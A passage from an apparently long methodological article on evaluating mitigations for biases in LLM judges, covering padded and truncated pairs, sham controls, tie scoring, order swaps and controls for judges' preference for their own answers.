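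Another problem with the 16 reversed pairs is that the longer text is not a padded copy of the shorter one. These pairs may account for much of Llama's score of +0.44, which means that Llama chose the longer answer 22 more times than the shorter one. One of the corrected paper's main claims is still that there is a negative bias on the padded pairs "across all models", which seems to be left over from the scoring by slot. If Llama's slot score was indeed negative, at least 12 of those 22 must have come from the reversed pairs, because scoring by slot counts them with the opposite sign. That leaves at most 10 for the 34 properly padded pairs, a bias of no more than +0.29. Soumik kept the reversed pairs in the average, but reporting them separately would have been safer.

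The formatting pairs originally had a similar weakness, since the markdown version always came first. Soumik added 50 copies with the order reversed and averaged the two sets. Suppose a judge's signed score for markdown is +0.80 when markdown comes first and +0.60 when it comes second. If the two preferences add together, the preference for markdown is the average, +0.70, and the preference for the first slot is half the difference, +0.10. The tester should record both verdicts, because merging disagreements into ties, as an order swap does, would hide the position effect and could make the formatting preference look smaller.

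The two preferences don't always simply add together, because a judge may prefer the answer shown first only when one of the answers has the feature. To separate this from a general position bias, Zhao and colleagues also had Claude compare identical answers 1,200 times and DeepSeek 400 times.

### Separating a taste for length from a taste for completeness

Together, padded pairs and truncated pairs can show whether a judge rewards length or thoroughness. Soumik made the truncated pairs by cutting answers at sentence boundaries, from an average of 485 words to about 182.

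| What the judge favours | Padded pairs | Truncated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Picks the longer answer | Picks the complete answer |
| Completeness | Calls a tie, or picks the shorter answer | Picks the complete answer |
| Brevity | Picks the shorter answer | Picks the truncated answer |
| Neither length nor completeness | No preference | Right about half the time |

The padded pairs separate a preference for length from a preference for completeness. The truncated pairs are needed to tell whether a judge that prefers the shorter answer is penalising padding or favouring anything short. Claude's score of −0.12 on the padded pairs shows a small preference for shorter answers, but this didn't extend to incomplete ones, since it chose the complete answer in all 25 truncated pairs. GPT-4o was similar, scoring −0.04 on the padded pairs and choosing the complete answer in 96% of the truncated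 ones.

Most real judges will have a mixture of these preferences. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results (+0.40 and 100%) fit a pure preference for length, but they also fit a preference for completeness combined with some preference for padding.

Testing a judge after a mitigation also requires both kinds of pair. Soumik's combined mitigation lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the padded pairs, but it raised GPT-4o's from −0.04 to +0.28, Claude's from −0.12 to +0.14, and Llama's from +0.44 to +0.56. Llama's accuracy on the truncated pairs also rose from 88% to 100%, which could reflect either better judgment or a stronger preference for length. Fifty pairs are too few to be sure of each change, but the padded-pair score rose for four of the five judges.

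The truncated pairs always put the complete answer first, so a judge that always chose the first answer would get every pair right. Showing each pair in both orders fixes this. The cuts are also so deep that the better answer is easy to spot. Removing a single necessary step would be a harder test.

Another kind of pair would set length against completeness. A tester could take a complete 120-word repair guide and make a second version by removing one essential step and padding the rest to 250 words. The judge should choose the short guide if it rewards completeness and the long one if it mainly rewards length.

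### Choosing which pairs to keep

Some pairs will fail the checks, and the tester has to drop them. But if the tester uses the judge's own scores to choose which pairs to keep, the selection can create or hide the effect under study.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, started from the same 142 questions that Guiming Chen's group published. They scored the answers with a judge built on GPT-4o and kept the 50 questions whose answers scored highest, typically 9 or 10 out of 10. GPT-4o then wrote 11 biased variants of each clean answer. They kept a variant only if the GPT-4o judge still gave it 9 or more, and otherwise sent it back to be improved. GPT-4o was also one of the six judges they tested. They concluded that leading judges are robust to biased inputs and generally give them lower scores than clean answers.

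A tester may reasonably want every variant to look like a good answer, but starting with answers near the top of the scale can hide some of a bias that raises scores. Suppose a fake citation adds one point, up to the maximum of 10. Answers that scored 7, 8, 9 and 10 would then score 8, 9, 10 and 10, an average gain of 0.75. If the tester had kept only the 9 and the 10, the average gain would be 0.5, because an answer already at 10 can't score any higher.

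Filtering the variants by score hides a bias that lowers scores. Suppose the citation lowers the scores of half the answers by three points and leaves the rest unchanged, for an average effect of −1.5. A rule that rejects every variant below 9 removes all the penalised ones, and the average effect among the remaining variants is zero. Sending low-scoring variants back for improvement may also make them differ from the clean answers in general quality as well as in the suspect feature.

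The published averages seem inconsistent with the filter. GPT-4o gave the clean answers 9.12 on average, the wordy variants 8.78 and those with factual errors 4.00. If every variant had scored at least 9 in the filter, the same judge should not have given one group an average of 4.00. The filter may have used a different prompt from the detailed rubric behind these averages, but in that case it did not ensure high scores in the main test. Scores from judges not used in the selection, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, are more useful, although the questions were still selected using GPT-4o's scores.

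It is safer to select pairs by their text and by human checks of their content, before running the judge under test on them. The tester should also report how many pairs were dropped and why. Selecting by the judge's response is acceptable while developing a mitigation. For example, *Inside the Unfair Judge* finds the internal direction associated with a bias using only answers whose scores shifted by a set margin, then tests the direction on inputs outside that group. A final test using the same selection would have shown little about how the correction affects ordinary answers.

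Evaluators should set aside the pairs for the final test before tuning begins. Splitting the pairs by question is best because it keeps all versions of an answer, including reversed copies and paraphrases, on the same side. Otherwise, someone could tune a mitigation on one copy and test it on another. Evaluators can also hold back whole subjects. *Inside the Unfair Judge* keeps three of its nine benchmarks out of training and uses them to check whether its method for predicting bad scores works on unfamiliar material.

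Testers should also reserve at least one rewriting model for the final test. Texts padded by one model tend to share stock phrases, and a mitigation can learn to recognise those phrases without removing the length bias. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge a related risk in their pairs, which were partly built from templates: patterns in the wording could reveal the altered version. In Soumik's set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the pairs for length, position and formatting, and was also one of the five judges. Soumik warns that the model's padding may not resemble what people write.

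The final test should therefore include pairs from a rewriting model in a different family and, ideally, some edited by hand. If the mitigation reduces bias only on pairs from the original rewriter, it has probably learned that model's phrasing.

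## Control conditions that tell less bias from more noise

In the earlier example, a judge's signed bias score for citations fell from +0.40 to +0.20 because half its verdicts had become coin flips. A mitigation that really halved the preference would give the same score, and so would one that turned half the verdicts into ties.

| What the mitigation did | Bias score | Better answer picked | Worse answer picked | Tie |
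|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | +0.40 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Halved the preference | +0.20 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Turned half the verdicts into coin flips | +0.20 | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Turned half the verdicts into ties | +0.20 | 45% | 5% | 50% |

*An invented example. The last three columns refer to the pairs with a clearly better answer.*

The bias score can't distinguish the last three rows, but the judge's verdicts on the clear pairs can. If a share *q* of all verdicts becomes random or tied, the bias score and the judge's lead on the clear pairs (the share of right verdicts minus the share of wrong ones) both shrink to (1 − *q*) times their old values. Here the lead drops from 0.80 to 0.40 in both of the bad cases. If a mitigation cuts the bias score by three quarters but the lead by only one quarter, evenly spread noise can't be the whole explanation.

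Real noise, though, is concentrated in close calls, and counterfactual pairs are close calls by design. A test needs several controls because a mitigation could make verdicts on the bias pairs nearly random while accuracy on the clear pairs stays at 90%.

| Control | What it can rule out | Result that counts against the mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs, with and without the mitigation | Random variation | The bias falls by no more than it varies between runs of the unmodified judge, or the mitigated judge repeats its verdicts less often |
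| Sham mitigation of equal length and computation | An effect of any longer prompt or extra call | The sham lowers the bias about as much |
| Identical answers | A preference created by the procedure | The judge starts to favour one of two identical texts |
| Clear-quality pairs | Noise and excessive ties | The judge picks the better answer less often |
| Pairs in which the answer with the feature is better | Blanket rejection of the feature | The judge picks the better answer less often on these pairs |

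Tests of self-preference also need answers from other models as a control. A mitigation that passes all five checks may still increase a different bias.

### Repeated runs

A judge can give different verdicts on the same answers even when the sampling temperature is zero. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the same answers to 50 prompts ten times at temperature zero. It gave the same verdict all ten times on 40 of the prompts. On the other ten, two runs disagreed about a third of the time, so the average disagreement rate across all prompts was 6.4%. The overall winner was the same in every run. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a higher average disagreement rate of 13.6%, and the rate was above 20% on more than a quarter of its questions. On average, a majority vote needed 11 runs to have a 95% chance of matching the 50-run verdict.

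The tester should run the bias pairs themselves more than once under both the old and the new procedure. If a judge used to give the same verdicts every time and now decides a fixed half of the pairs by coin flip, two runs will agree on only 75% of pairs. A mitigation that really weakens the preference needn't lower the agreement between runs.

Repeats matter even more when the measure ignores direction, because noise then adds to the apparent bias. Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, had models rate edited images from 1 to 10, with and without cues that left the edit intact. They compared the average size of the change in rating with two estimates of noise, one from rating 200 images again and the other from a "zero-dose" condition with no actual cue. Naming a model as the image's author changed Gemini 3.5's instruction-following rating by 1.78 points, but the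 zero-dose condition changed it by 1.75, so the name had almost no visible effect. An irrelevant sticker on the image changed Kimi K2.5's rating by 1.05 points, against noise of about 0.27, which is much better evidence of bias.

A judge can give consistent results across repeated runs and still be biased. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes judges with a repeat reliability above 0.95 and a severe position bias.

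### Sham mitigations

A sham mitigation resembles the real one but lacks its supposed active part. If the mitigation is a 100-word warning about citations, the sham could be a 100-word paragraph about something irrelevant to the answers, such as British versus American spelling. If the mitigation has the judge review its verdict for bias, the sham could have it review the verdict without mentioning bias. The real version's gain over the sham is the effect of the active part.

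Control conditions are needed because irrelevant text easily moves verdicts. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) attached placebo labels, which carried no relevant information, to pairs of answers from a single model. With an ordinary prompt, the labels shifted Gemma's verdicts towards one side by 0.42 and raised Qwen2.5-7B's share of ties by 0.27. The prompting method SCoT made most judges more responsive to the placebo, increasing Llama's shift from 0.18 to 0.56, while another method, PBP, kept every shift at or below 0.01. The paper counts movement into ties separately from movement towards either answer. Testers should do the same, because a judge that declares more ties can otherwise look as if it has become fair.

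### Pairs with a known right verdict

A judge comparing two identical answers should call a tie, or split its choices evenly if it has to pick one. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, Claude and DeepSeek called every identical pair a tie. But when only one answer had citations, both judges' preference for it varied with the order of the answers. A test on identical answers alone would have missed this position effect. This control is also easy to pass, since a judge that calls every pair a tie gets a perfect score.

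Pairs with a clear difference in quality expose that judge, but they can be too easy to reveal a subtler loss of accuracy. Zhao and colleagues tried five prompts of increasing strictness about citations. Under the strictest, GPT-5.5 declared a tie on every pair of equivalent general-knowledge answers, which eliminated its preference for cited ones. The researchers report that judges still chose the correct answer over a wrong one at least 93% of the time, although their detailed figures come from a different, two-step procedure.

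The next test used 100 pairs in which both answers reached the right conclusion, but the answer with citations left out or weakened a necessary step in the supporting evidence. Two annotators both preferred the complete, uncited answer in 91 of them.

| Judge | No warning | Mild warning | Ignore citation format | Correctness first | Tie if both are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 2.0 |
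| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 91.0 | 71.5 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5 | 96.5 | 82.5 | 79.0 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5 | 97.5 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 25.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100.0 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 43.0 | 52.0 |

*Percentage of verdicts for the more complete answer, from Zhao and colleagues. Nearly all the other verdicts were ties.*

The last column reflects little more than the judge following its prompt, which said to call a tie whenever both final answers were correct. The column before it is more worrying, because that prompt explicitly allowed the judge to prefer the answer with more complete support, yet Claude's rate still fell by 28.5 points and Gemma's by 57. Claude's extra ties were also poorly placed. People had called ties on only 12% of the items where Claude did, barely above the 9% for all items.

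Zhao and colleagues avoid these losses with a two-step procedure that first rewrites both answers as plain records of their claims and support, then compares the records. Judges using it picked the more complete answer 96.5 to 100% of the time. But the procedure uses about four times as many tokens as a single call, and they didn't compare it with a sham procedure that used as many tokens. They also acknowledge that the first step records missing support, so it may already do part of the judging.

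The cited answer is the worse one in all 100 of those pairs, so a judge that simply rejected anything with a citation would have scored 100%. Detecting this requires pairs in which the cited answer is better. Zhao and colleagues included such pairs for plain factual errors, with the citations on the correct answer, but not for the smaller gaps in quality.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) explains the problem using signal detection theory, which separates how well a judge distinguishes good work from bad (its sensitivity) from how readily it rejects any work (its criterion). Accuracy can rise because the judge distinguishes them better or because it rejects work more readily. A tester can tell which has happened by using equal numbers of pairs where the better answer has the feature and pairs where the worse answer has it.

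### The order swap and its ties

Soumik's test of an order swap that records disagreements as ties shows how much these controls, and the scoring of ties, can affect a conclusion. The test used about 200 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is always better. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from .835 to .760 and GPT-4o's from .734 to .623. Llama's loss of 6.5 points was also statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, while Claude lost 4 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 1.5.

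LLMBar is a good positive control. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, 2023) built it from 419 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't. In 319 of them, the worse answer tends to look better, for example because it is more polished. Two experts who didn't know the intended verdicts agreed on 94% of a sample of 80 pairs. Because only one answer in each pair follows the instruction, a tie is never the right verdict, and Soumik scores every tie as an error.

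This rule makes a loss almost inevitable. Let *c* be the share of pairs that the judge gets right in both orders, *w* the share it gets wrong in both, and *d* the share on which the two verdicts disagree. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is right, so the judge's average accuracy over single calls is *c* + *d*/2. After the swap, its accuracy is

- *c* if ties count as errors,
- *c* + *d*/2 if ties earn half credit,
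- *c*/(*c* + *w*) if the evaluator leaves ties out.

If ties count as errors, the swap can only lower accuracy compared with the average single call. If ties get half credit, the swap doesn't change accuracy. If ties are left out, the swap raises accuracy as long as the judge is right more often than wrong when its two verdicts agree.

Soumik's published accuracies allow a rough estimate of all three, assuming that the judge rarely declares a tie in a single call and that the original order is no easier to judge than the reverse.

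| Judge | Single call | Swap, ties as errors | Swap, half credit | Swap, ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .835 | .760 | about .84 | about .89, on 85% of pairs |
| GPT-4o | .734 | .623 | about .73 | about .80, on 78% of pairs |
| Llama 3.3 | .665 | .600 | about .67 | about .69, on 87% of pairs |

*The first two columns of figures are Soumik's. The last two are estimates from the formulas above.*

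So the same verdicts could support the conclusion that the swap does harm, does nothing or helps. Soumik rejects half credit because the systems that use a judge need a definite verdict. But such a system has to break ties somehow, and a coin flip earns half credit on average. Rankings often count a tie as half a win for each system, as *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) does. Soumik's rule suits a judge that has to catch bad answers one at a time, because a tie then means the judge missed one. For a leaderboard, half credit is closer to how the verdicts will be used, and with half credit the finding of harm mostly disappears.

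The effect of the swap also depends on the make-up of the test set. On MT-Bench, where 24% of the human labels are ties, the swap raised GPT-4o's ties from 14 to 83 out of 400 and slightly raised its agreement with people, from .650 to .665. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that such inconsistency comes mostly from close pairs, where even a well-calibrated judge would often be inconsistent. That defence works for MT-Bench but not for LLMBar, where the experts could nearly always tell which answer was better.

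The right control for an order swap is to query the judge twice in the same order and, as with the swap, count disagreement as a tie. Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison for image edits. Repeating a query reversed 1.0 to 10.5% of verdicts, depending on the judge, while swapping the order reversed up to 60.9%, so order clearly mattered for the worst judge. The LLMBar losses are harder to interpret. The estimates above imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts disagreed on about 15% of pairs when the order was swapped. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, the same model disagreed with itself on 6.4% of pairs without a swap. If that rate also held on LLMBar, noise would account for over two fifths of the disagreements.

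Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4 reason through each pair of answers in both orders. If its preferences conflicted, it read both lines of reasoning and made a final choice instead of declaring a tie. Average accuracy was 83.0%, up from 80.2% when GPT-4 reasoned in only one order. The share of pairs with the same verdict whichever answer came first rose from 88.3% to 96.2%. The paper reports accuracy and consistency separately, which is better than a single score that can depend on how ties are treated.

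### A mitigation in which the judge reviews itself

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested two mitigations on seven biases, with 500 examples of each. "Bias-aware prompting" warns the judge about a named bias before it decides. In "self-debiasing", the judge decides, then examines its verdict for signs of the bias and decides again. The largest gain was for authority bias, where the warning raised the accuracy of Gemma 4 26B from 0.510 to 0.748, and self-debiasing raised it to 0.656.

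This test used questions that people often answer wrongly. A Llama model added invented citations to the wrong answer and rewrote the right answer to sound casual or hesitant. The judge then had to choose one, with no option of a tie.

More noise can't explain Gemma's gain, because random verdicts would pull its accuracy towards 50% and it started at 51%. The gain was 119 more correct verdicts in 500, far too many to be chance. The warning changed how the judge responded to these answers, but the study can't show whether Gemma became better at identifying correct answers or just less likely to favour answers with citations.

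The citations are always on the wrong answer, so a judge that rejected every cited answer would score 100%. The warning also comes close to describing the right answer, because it tells the judge that an answer which "sounds casual, informal, or like a layperson's opinion" may still be correct, and not to penalise an answer for sounding unsure. Yin and colleagues report that self-debiasing never turned a correct verdict into an incorrect one, and conclude that it does not over-correct. But distrusting citations can only help on these pairs, so a judge that over-corrected would still give correct verdicts.

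They did run several useful controls. They randomized the position of the correct answer and checked 50 altered examples of each new bias by hand. They also told Claude Opus 4.6 either that the verdict under review was its own or that it came from another model. The stated source changed the results by at most 0.8 points, so Claude wasn't simply defending its own choice.

Another control is close to a sham for self-debiasing. Claude reviewed its verdict for "any systematic bias", without being told which one to look for. On authority bias, accuracy was 0.788 with no review, 0.808 with this general review and 0.844 with a review that named the bias. About a third of the gain therefore didn't depend on naming the bias. A fuller sham would ask the judge to recheck its verdict without mentioning bias. Bias-aware prompting, which produced the headline gain, had no sham control.

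The study also lacks repeated runs of the unmodified judge, which its own results suggest are needed. After self-debiasing, Claude's consistency across orders was 0.918, 0.926 and 0.912 in three nearly identical conditions. Yin and colleagues count improvements in 20 of 21 combinations of judge and bias, but some are smaller than the spread among those three scores, such as Claude's rise from 0.990 to 0.994 on confident wording.

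Accuracy on the same pairs without the citations is also missing. If Gemma picks the right answer 76% of the time when neither answer has been altered, then 0.748 means the warning removed almost the whole effect. If it picks the right answer 95% of the time, the citations still lower accuracy by about 20 points despite the warning. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports accuracy on the original pairs next to each judge's sensitivity to bias, which makes this comparison possible.

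The most important missing control would put the invented citations on the correct answers. Suppose Gemma gets 95% of these pairs right without the warning. If the warning helps Gemma ignore the citations, accuracy should stay near 95%. If it only makes Gemma less inclined to choose cited answers, a standard signal detection model predicts a fall to about 84%. Average accuracy across pairs with the citations on the correct answer and on the wrong answer would still rise, from 73% to about 80%, because Gemma favored cited answers too much without the warning. Shifting the judge against cited answers can therefore be an improvement, but it becomes over-correction when the judge does worse on correct answers with citations than on correct answers without them. The study already has the questions and rewriting prompts, so this control would have been easy to add.

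### Holding the judged text fixed

If the model that writes the answers sees the same prompt as the judge, changing that prompt can also change the answers being judged. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) faced this problem in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* when evaluating answers to questions about videos. One model wrote the answers, and a small Llama judge accepted or rejected them by comparing them with a reference. Both models saw the same worked examples, each with a yes or no verdict.

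The video model's measured accuracy on one benchmark was 82% when three of the four examples had yes verdicts and one had a no, and between 54% and 58% with the other four sets of examples. The video model might have learned something from the examples, or the judge might have become more lenient.

Ahmad and colleagues used 200 questions for which the video model's answers were byte-for-byte identical under every set of examples, so any change in the verdicts had to come from the judge. The judge accepted 86% of these answers with the mostly-yes examples and 55 to 58% with the balanced or mostly-no ones. People accepted 56.5%. The jump in accuracy was therefore largely due to the judge being more lenient.

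| Examples shown to the judge | Judge's acceptance rate | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One yes, three no | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 63 |
| Two yes, two no (first set) | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 82 |
| Two yes, two no (second set) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 69 |
| Three yes, one no | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 73 |

*Results for the 200 fixed answers on the first benchmark, from Ahmad and colleagues. The totals are sums of their figures.*

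The lenient judge makes about as many errors as the others, so overall agreement with people would not have exposed its leniency. The acceptance rate, however, can miss inaccuracy. With the first balanced set, the judge's acceptance rate is only one point from the human rate, but it is wrong about 82 of the 200 answers. The rates are close because its mistakes in the two directions nearly cancel out. A mitigation could therefore bring the acceptance rate close to the human rate and still leave a judge this inaccurate.

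Holding the text fixed rules out changes in the answers but not other differences between the sets of examples. The only mostly-yes set also had a different mix of question types. Ahmad and colleagues give reasons to think the mix had little effect, such as modest differences in accuracy between question types, but a mostly-yes set with the usual mix would have been a better test.

It is also a little surprising that the answers stayed identical, since the paper argues elsewhere that the examples change how the video model writes. Testers can ensure the answers are identical by saving one set and having the judge score it under every condition, including the sham.

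If a mitigation adds worked examples to the prompt, the tester should try several sets of examples. Ahmad and colleagues tested prompts with a single example. The first set they drew raised measured accuracy on the first benchmark by 16.1 points over no example, but the average gain over five sets was 5.9 points, which they couldn't distinguish from zero.

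## Testing corrections for a judge's preference for its own answers

A judge that picks its own answer 80% of the time may be biased, or its answer may be better that often. Chen and colleagues found that models that solved more problems were more accurate judges, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 across mathematics, factual questions and code. Much of a strong model's preference for its own work may therefore be justified.

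Looking only at questions the judge itself answered wrongly removes this explanation, but the judge is least able to grade answers to questions it couldn't solve. Suppose a judge works out a probability as 1/3 when the right answer is 1/4. It will probably reject 1/4 whoever wrote it. If it picks its own answer, we can't tell whether it favours its own work or is repeating its mistake.

Changing the author's name on an answer tests only whether a judge favours its own name. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), four models scored cybersecurity defence plans, first without names and then with the names switched, so that each judge saw another model's plan labelled as its own. Over 108 comparisons, the judge's own name changed the score by 0.0 on average, so these judges didn't favour their own names. They might still favour their own way of writing, which this test can't detect.

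### Unearned credit and unrecognised merit

Self-preference is legitimate when the judge's own answer is the better one and illegitimate when it is the worse one. Let *A* be the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is better. Let *L* be how often the judge picks its own answer in those pairs, and *I* how often it does so in the rest. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, define the bias as the judge's overall rate of choosing itself minus *A*, and split it into two parts:

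bias = (1 − *A*) × *I* − *A* × (1 − *L*).

The first part is unearned credit, and the part subtracted from it is unrecognised merit. Suppose a judge wrote the better answer in 70 of 100 pairs, and it picks its own answer in 63 of those 70 and in 15 of the other 30. It has picked its own answer 78 times, which is eight more than the number of pairs in which that answer was better. The eight is the 15 cases of unearned credit minus the seven cases of unrecognised merit.

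The two parts can cancel out. A judge that picked its own answer in a random 70% of pairs would give itself 21 unearned wins and miss 21 earned ones. Its bias would be zero even though its verdicts did not depend on quality. A mitigation could reach zero in the same way, so a tester should report *I* and *L* separately.

### Another model's wrong answer as a control

Roytburg's team measured how much of *I* comes from the difficulty of the questions. They took questions that the judge had answered wrongly and had it compare its answer to each with a rival's correct one. They then repeated the comparison with another model's wrong answer to the same question in place of the judge's. The judge can't favour itself in the second comparison, so only the excess, which is how much more often it chose the wrong answer when that answer was its own, can be self-preference.

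They used the judge's probability for each verdict, averaged over both orders of the answers. If several models had failed the same question, they averaged over all of those substitutes. For open-ended tasks, an answer counted as "wrong" if a panel of other models, or in one case GPT-5, rated it worse than the rival's. They then used a one-sided paired test to check whether the excess was above zero.

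Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier studies, including one that tried to hide authorship by paraphrasing. Across 37,448 pairs, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. In 44% of the experiments, the remaining self-preference was zero or negative.

| Judge | Task | Picks its own wrong answer | Picks another model's wrong answer | Excess | Cases |
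|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Mathematics | 30.6% | 35.7% | −5.1 | 144 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Factual questions | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Factual questions | 53.9% | 51.1% | +2.8 | 173 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Open-ended requests | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 | 324 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 | 104 |

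*Average probabilities from Roytburg and colleagues. The control rates are calculated from the other two figures.*

Qwen2.5-72B's measured self-preference falls from 54.1% to an excess of 20.0 points, so over a third of it remains. Llama-3.2-3B's falls from 30.6% to −5.1 points, so it was more likely to choose another model's wrong answer than its own.

The control can also change which judges seem to favor their own answers least. On coding problems, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answers 25.8% of the time, tied for third-lowest among 11 judges. But its excess over the control was the highest, at 10.3 points, so a team choosing a judge by the uncorrected rate could have picked the one that most favored its own answers.

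Individual judges can still have substantial self-preference despite the 89.6% figure. On the mathematics problems, the control accounted for 98.8% of self-preference on average, but only 63% for Qwen2.5-72B. The average was high partly because seven of the 11 judges had a negative excess, so the control accounted for more than 100% of their self-preference.

Qwen2.5-72B's result is uncertain because the model made so few mistakes. With 20 cases, the published significance level implies a margin of error of about ±10 points on its excess. The 86% that Chen and colleagues report for the same judge in mathematics is even less certain. It is an unweighted average of the rates against seven rivals, which were 100% against five of them, 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small. A strong judge rarely fails a problem that a weak rival solves, so several of the 100% figures must be based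 on very few cases.

### Whether the substitute answers are a fair match

Two wrong answers to the same question can differ in how convincing they are. A small model's wrong answer may be obvious nonsense, while a large model's may contain one subtle slip. The control hides self-preference if the substitutes are more convincing than the judge's own answers, and creates a false appearance of it if they are less convincing.

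Roytburg and colleagues argue that the substitutes are well matched overall, because the judges' success rates correlate at 0.85 with those of the models that supplied their substitutes. But some results look like what poor matching would produce. On factual questions, the excess rose with model size within the Qwen2.5 family, from 2.8 to 19.3 points. GPT-4's summaries were compared with substitutes from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and a 405-billion-parameter Llama, so its excess of −22.8 may simply mean that the newer models wrote better summaries.

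They also repeated the analysis with stricter choices of substitute, once using only the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy and once using only substitutes that gave the same wrong final answer as the judge.

| Judge | All substitutes | Two closest in accuracy | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | +12.8 | +7.9 | +7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +11.6 | +3.9 | +11.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +4.4 | +2.1 | +13.5 |
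| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.8 | −3.9 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.5 | −3.7 | −5.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B | −6.8 | +3.2 | −4.1 |

*Excess in percentage points, averaged over mathematics, factual questions and code, for six of the 11 judges. From Roytburg and colleagues. Standard errors are 1.5 to 1.9 points in the first column of figures, 2.4 to 4.2 in the second and 1.9 to 2.8 in the third.*

The excess changed sign for four judges: the last three in the table and Qwen2.5-14B, whose excess was close to zero throughout. The paper counts only two and describes the results as consistent. The substitutes closest in accuracy also reduced the excess of the top three judges by a third to two thirds, and only Qwen2.5-72B's stayed more than two standard errors above zero. Differences in ability therefore probably explain some of the original excess, but the estimates are too noisy to say how much.

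The substitutes with the same wrong answer test another explanation, that a judge favours its own answer because it rates the conclusion as correct. A judge that rates 1/3 as the correct probability would favour any answer of 1/3, whoever wrote it. When both answers reached the same wrong conclusion, the top three judges still favoured their own by 8 to 13 points. This is the study's best evidence that some self-preference is real, though the judges' explanations may also have been more persuasive than the substitutes'.

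Judges may favour answers from other models in their own family as well as their own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies this by having judges score only other models' answers and crossing the judge's family with that of the model that wrote the answer. If a Qwen judge favours all Qwen models, substitutes from Qwen would raise the control rate and hide part of the preference. Leaving out same-family substitutes made little difference to Roytburg's results, but the check is easy enough that a tester should always run it.

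### Does reasoning before the verdict help?

Chen's group concludes that reasoning reduces illegitimate self-preference. They compared judges that gave a verdict immediately with the same judges reasoning step by step, and with models trained to reason at length. Roytburg's team then tested step-by-step reasoning with their control. Both groups report results for the same five judges, so their averages can be compared.

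| Task | Own wrong answer picked: no reasoning | Step by step | Long reasoning | Excess over control: no reasoning | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50.2% | 29.3% | 21.7% | +2.1 | +8.5 |
| Factual questions | 65.9% | 54.1% | 48.8% | +12.8 | +2.7 |
| Code | 52.2% | 32.0% | 11.1% | +4.8 | +2.1 |

*Averages over five judges, calculated from the results of Chen and colleagues (percentages) and Roytburg and colleagues (excess in points).*

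Step-by-step reasoning made every judge in Chen's experiments less likely to pick its own wrong answers on every task. But reasoning should also make a judge better at spotting other models' mistakes. Suppose reasoning lowers the rate at which a judge picks its own wrong answers from 60% to 35%, and the rate for other models' wrong answers from 40% to 20%. The rate for its own answers falls by 25 points, but the gap between the two rates falls by only five, from 20 to 15. Chen's experiments have no control using other models' wrong answers, so they can't show how much of the drop comes from less self-preference and how much from better judging.

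Some of the fall could also come from judgments that became ties. Chen and colleagues allowed ties, and recorded one when the judge's choice changed with the order of the answers. A judge that stopped picking its own wrong answer may therefore not have started picking the right one. Another problem with the long-reasoning results is that they come from different models, each judging its own answers, and those models failed different questions.

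Roytburg's team reports figures that are more favourable to reasoning than its own conclusion, which is that the benefit is inconsistent, with self-preference rising among Qwen judges and on factual questions. On factual questions, the excess fell for all five judges, even though the uncorrected rate rose for four of them. Across the three tasks, the excess fell in 11 of 15 cases, sometimes to well below zero. The main exception was mathematics, where Qwen2.5-14B's excess rose from −2.8 to +18.4.

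These comparisons aren't reliable either, because the number of cases changed so much. On factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B had 58 cases without reasoning and 591 with it, so the two results can't be based on the same set of cases. A fair test would use the same wrong answers and the same substitutes in both conditions.

Reasoning probably makes judges better at grading answers to questions they got wrong themselves, which may be enough for a team that only wants more correct verdicts. The evidence that reasoning reduces self-preference is mixed.

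The judge's own reasoning is also separate from the reasoning behind the answer. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that showing judges an answer's reasoning chain misled them in much the same way whether or not the answer was their own. A test of reasoning as a mitigation should therefore show the judge the same finished answers in every condition.

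### Equal-quality pairs and a third-party baseline

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares equally good answers instead of wrong ones. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote none of the answers, scored each answer out of 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

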